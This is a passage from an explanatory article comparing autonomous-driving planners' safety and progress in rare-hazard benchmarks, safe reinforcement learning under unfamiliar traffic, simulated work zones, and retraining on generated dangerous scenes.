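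|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.242 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| PDM Hybrid | Rules and learning | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM Closed | Rules | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| IDM | Rules | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 0.604 | 0.432 | 0.258 |

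Diffusion Planner's nearly full progress and poor safety would fit the safety-specific hypothesis, but they would also fit a planner that wrongly predicted that the child would stay on the pavement, since a collision doesn't reduce the progress score in this part of the benchmark. A prediction failure can therefore lower safety without lowering progress, even when every trip contains a hazard.

PLUTO made almost as much progress as Diffusion Planner and was far safer, so greater progress alone does not explain the low safety scores. Using written rules did not guarantee safety either. IDM, which follows its lane and keeps a gap to whatever is ahead, scored only 0.507. PDM Closed is also rule-based, but it simulates several possible paths and checks them for collisions before picking one.

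There is no fair baseline yet for measuring how far each planner's scores fell from ordinary driving. Gu and colleagues do not report results for the same scenes without the added characters. The standard nuPlan score comes from other scenes and combines collisions, progress, comfort and speeding into one number, so a comparison with it would mix the effect of the rare events with changes in the scenes and the scoring. Running the same scenes without the added characters would provide the baseline, much as Fail2Drive's paired routes do.

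### Ruling out unavoidable crashes

A collision is evidence about a planner only if a better planner could have prevented it. Suppose that another car cuts in ahead and holds a steady speed, and that the test car is closing on it at speed $\Delta v$. If the test car takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at rate $b$, it avoids contact only if the gap is at least

$$g = \Delta v\,t + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}$$

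At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a car that takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 18 metres to avoid a crash. If the other car cuts in at 12 metres and there is no room to swerve, the test car will hit it whatever its software recognised or prioritised. The answer to the second of the four questions is then no, because the car could not perform the safe action.

The program in Zeng, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* generates dangerous scenes and checks that each one has a safe response. It first plans another car's dangerous move against a test car that doesn't react. It then fixes that move and searches for a safe response, which can use information about the other car only from the moment the danger begins. Otherwise the test car could slow down before there was anything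 to react to, and an impossible scene would look survivable. The program accepts a scene only if both cars' movements satisfy a written specification.

The order of the stages matters, as the team shows with a cut-in on the US-101 freeway. When the program adjusted both cars to satisfy the test car's safety requirements, it moved the attacker away until there was no attack. When it planned the attack against a test car that was already responding, the attacker adjusted to the response, cut in and braked to a standstill. With the stages in the right order, the test car could escape by braking at 2.8 m/s². Learned planners failed more often in the generated scenes than in the original scenes, and the escape shows that such failures weren't inevitable. However, the escape assumes exact knowledge of the other car's position and speed, which a real car wouldn't have.

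Gu and colleagues don't report checking whether the collisions in SemanticPlan's tests were avoidable. The added pedestrians follow saved paths, so they don't step back from an approaching car as real people might. But every planner faced the same saved paths, which allows a partial check. An unavoidable collision would have given every planner a safety score of zero on that run, so PDM Hybrid's average of 0.774 means that at most 23% of runs could have been unavoidable. Diffusion Planner's average was 0.349 lower, and at least that much of its lost score came from runs that PDM Hybrid handled better.

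### What more stopping costs

SemanticPlan's second group of tests, the semantic track, covers situations where the car has to follow a rule specific to the scene. It may have to stay clear of medics treating an injured person, or obey a police officer who tells it to stop. In other scenes it has to honk to make progress, such as when a cat is asleep on the road. Progress in this track stops counting at the first safety violation, so a car can't raise its score by hitting someone and driving on.

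Gu and colleagues tested IDM alone and with each of two versions of a language model that receives short written descriptions of what people nearby are doing. The first version could change lanes and honk, but IDM still controlled the speed. The second could also stop the car.

| Planner | Progress | Rule penalty | Progress where honking is needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.499 | 0.353 |
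| IDM with language model | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.389 |
| The same, with stop decisions | 0.395 | 0.146 | 0.335 | 0.309 |

Adding stop decisions cut the penalty by about three quarters and progress by a third. This suggests that many of the earlier violations came from a missing ability, since the first version had no direct way to stop the car even if it detected an officer's signal to stop.

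The second version stopped too readily. The benchmark counts waiting in a safe place as completing the task when stopping is the right response, so the lost progress must come mostly from stops that were unnecessary or too long. A rough score for the rule-specific scenes, calculated by multiplying average progress by one minus the average penalty, rises from 0.26 to 0.34 with stop decisions. The lower overall score therefore seems to come from the scenes where the car should have honked and moved on.

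### Reward and violations in unfamiliar traffic

Safe reinforcement learning trains a driving policy by trial and error, using the constrained optimisation described earlier, and its tests report both reward and cost. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained policies with five algorithms on 5,000 recorded scenes from either Waymo's public data or nuPlan, and tested them on 1,000 scenes from each dataset. The reward depends mainly on progress and lane keeping. The cost rises by 2 for each time step in which the car is in a collision or off the road.

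Comparing policies on the same test scenes avoids confusing an unfamiliar test with a harder one. The next table gives results on Waymo's scenes, first for policies trained on Waymo's data and then for those trained on nuPlan.

| Algorithm | Reward, familiar to unfamiliar | Cost | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 76.3 to 61.2 | 2.00 to 2.12 | 88% to 76% |
| PPOLag | 65.1 to 56.9 | 2.03 to 3.49 | 81% to 75% |
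| TRPOPID | 51.9 to 33.3 | 1.15 to 2.95 | 67% to 42% |
| P3O | 83.8 to 65.4 | 1.96 to 2.22 | 89% to 74% |
| OnCRPO | 67.6 to 72.7 | 2.61 to 7.61 | 82% to 90% |

For four of the algorithms, both kinds of performance got worse in unfamiliar traffic, as the competence-gap hypothesis predicts. OnCRPO's results fit the safety-specific hypothesis. Its policy reached the destination more often when it had trained on other data, but its cost nearly tripled. The policy also left the road in only 16% of scenes, compared with 22%, so the extra cost probably came from collisions.

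OnCRPO did not show this pattern in the other direction. On nuPlan's scenes, training on Waymo's data instead of nuPlan's lowered its reward from 72.1 to 55.5 and raised its cost from 1.56 to 2.50. Traffic density may explain the difference. Waymo's scenes contain 85 vehicles on average and nuPlan's 52, so a policy trained on nuPlan had less practice on crowded streets. If it had learned to keep moving but not to avoid so many vehicles, it would reach its destination but have collisions on the way. That would be a competence gap, even though it would produce the pattern of reward and cost that the safety-specific hypothesis predicts.

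Averaged over the five algorithms, reward on Waymo's scenes fell by 16% and cost rose by 89%. These percentages aren't comparable, because cost started close to zero, so even a small absolute rise is a large percentage.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also gave each policy a prediction of how soon the next violation might occur. For OnCRPO in unfamiliar Waymo traffic, this halved the cost to 3.81, but the share of trips that reached the destination fell from 90% to 71%. For TRPOPID, it raised the cost from 2.95 to 5.43. The predictions did not reliably make the policies safer, and OnCRPO lowered its cost but made less progress, much like the SemanticPlan car that could stop.

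Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tested written limits on a policy's actions in simulated highway merging, varying traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. Under the strongest changes, a policy without limits averaged 165 time steps in violation and a reward of 178. Fixed limits reduced violations to 4.8 time steps and reward to 119. Limits that adapted to current and predicted conditions reduced violations to 1.6 time steps and reward to 110.

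The fixed limits prevented 97% of the violations, so a written constraint can remain effective when conditions change considerably. But Tomashevskiy gives exact figures only for the strongest changes, so we can't calculate how much less effective the fixed limits had become. The adaptive version also reads traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate them.

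### Simulated work zones

Closed lanes, which Waymo's cars repeatedly entered in 2026, are also hard for research models. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 76 work zones in CARLA and ran each in clear, foggy and stormy weather. They compared two versions of their model, BF++, with SimLingo and TransFuser++ on 211 routes.

| Model | Route completion | Fully successful routes | Collisions |
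|---|---|---|---|
| BF++ with camera and lidar | 87.0% | 34.3% | 47 |
| BF++ with camera | 87.3% | 31.3% | 45 |
| SimLingo | 74.0% | 37.4% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 50.2% | 1.5% | About 244 |

TransFuser++ completed only half of the average route and had more than one collision per route, so progress and safety were both poor. SimLingo had more collisions than BF++ but more fully successful routes. The comparison favours BF++, because Sahu and colleagues had trained it on work zones and did not retrain the other two. Both BF++ versions also use a separate lidar with a written rule that slows the car for anything in its path, so their fewer collisions can't be attributed to the learned model alone.

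BF++'s results in different towns are more useful, because the team measured recognition as well as collisions. They trained it in two simulated towns and held back four others. Its accuracy score for lane edges fell from 0.97 in the familiar towns to about 0.5 in the unfamiliar ones, and its score for the edges of work zones fell from about 0.72 to 0.17. In the team's analysis of the driving tests, 77% of collisions happened in two of the unfamiliar towns, which had at most 40% of the routes. The version with lidar had no collisions in its 48 runs in one of the familiar towns. Recognition and safety got worse together, as we would expect if the model couldn't interpret the unfamiliar layouts.

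In one unfamiliar town, BF++ located some of the work-zone edges but assigned them too little confidence to report them. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an edge from 0.30 to 0.03 raised its work-zone score from 0.08 to 0.36, without changing the edges it had drawn. A log listing only confident detections would make it seem that the model had missed the work zones entirely.

In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end planners on 85 simulated routes in a town that neither had trained in. Just over half of the routes contained highway work zones. UniAD's route completion averaged 80% and VAD's 76%, but VAD broke fewer rules. Its infraction factor, which is 1 for a perfect record, averaged 0.85, compared with 0.79 for UniAD. The researchers attribute this to UniAD's more aggressive driving. Each planner drove each route only once, and without matching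 results from a familiar town, the test doesn't show whether the unfamiliar roads harmed route completion or rule-following more.

### Retraining on fifty dangerous scenes

If driving models crash in rare situations because their training included too few of them, adding more should help. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to do this with two end-to-end models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. The researchers tested both models in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator that puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the car's way.

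The types of crash suggest that the collisions before retraining were not priority failures, even though both models had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of them. DiffusionDrive detected the vehicle and still hit it in 6.8% of the tests with stationary vehicles, compared with 52.5% of the frontal tests and 50.0% of the side tests. If the model gave too little weight to avoiding collisions, it should have hit stationary vehicles often too. It did badly when it had to predict where another vehicle was going and find a way around it, though those situations may also have left it less time to respond.

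For each model, Seyam and colleagues used a program to search for movements of another vehicle that would make that model crash. A second program rejected the 15% of scenes in which no escape path would keep the car four metres clear after a one-second reaction delay. The team turned 50 of the remaining scenes into realistic video, mixed them with ordinary driving, and retrained only the planning part of the model on the mixture. They also tried training on other kinds of scenes.

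| Added training scenes | SparseDrive collision rate | DiffusionDrive collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovering from small driving errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses not aimed at either model | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

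Ordinary driving changed little after training on the targeted attacks. On normal recorded scenes, the collision measure fell slightly for both models. SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres, and DiffusionDrive's stayed at about 0.58.

The detectors did not change during retraining, so better detection can't explain the improvement. The models could already detect the vehicles but lacked a response to them, and training on 50 examples taught them much of that response. This fits the competence-gap hypothesis, but quick improvement from training doesn't rule out a priority failure, since a small change in training also greatly reduced the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralization. The low rate of crashes into stationary vehicles is better evidence against a priority failure here.

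Other training experiments had similar results. When Xie and colleagues added simulated work zones to real training data, the share of moments when a planned path would hit something fell by 18 to 45%, while the distance between the planned and actual paths fell by only 7 to 15%. Models trained only on the simulated work zones did far worse on real roads, with average path errors of seven to nine metres.

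Some of the gain from such training may come from general caution. Zeng and colleagues also retrained a planner on their generated scenes, and the size of the improvement depended on the following distance in the example responses, not on the method that generated the scenes. A planner that learns to leave more room will avoid more crashes even if it has learned nothing specific to rare situations.

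### Does the gain reach other dangers?

Training with one kind of threatening vehicle helped with another. The attacks aimed at DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, yet its score in the frontal tests rose from 3.22 to 3.86 out of 5. After training on the scripted scenes, which contained only stationary and oncoming vehicles, SparseDrive's score against vehicles coming from the side rose from 3.40 to 4.14.

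How much of the benefit remained when a model trained on attacks aimed at another model depended on the model. SparseDrive kept 78% of its reduction in collisions when it trained on attacks aimed at DiffusionDrive, but DiffusionDrive kept only 37% of its reduction when it trained on attacks aimed at SparseDrive. The scripted scenes raised DiffusionDrive's score in the frontal tests only from 3.22 to 3.30, even though they included oncoming vehicles. To help much, the scenes apparently had to match the model's own weaknesses, not just contain more danger of the right type.

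Every generated scene contained one attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. Seyam and colleagues therefore found transfer only between different ways another vehicle can threaten the car. They did not test whether it extends to a child running into the road, or to a row of cones or a school bus's stop arm, where the car must obey a rule even though nothing is about to hit it.
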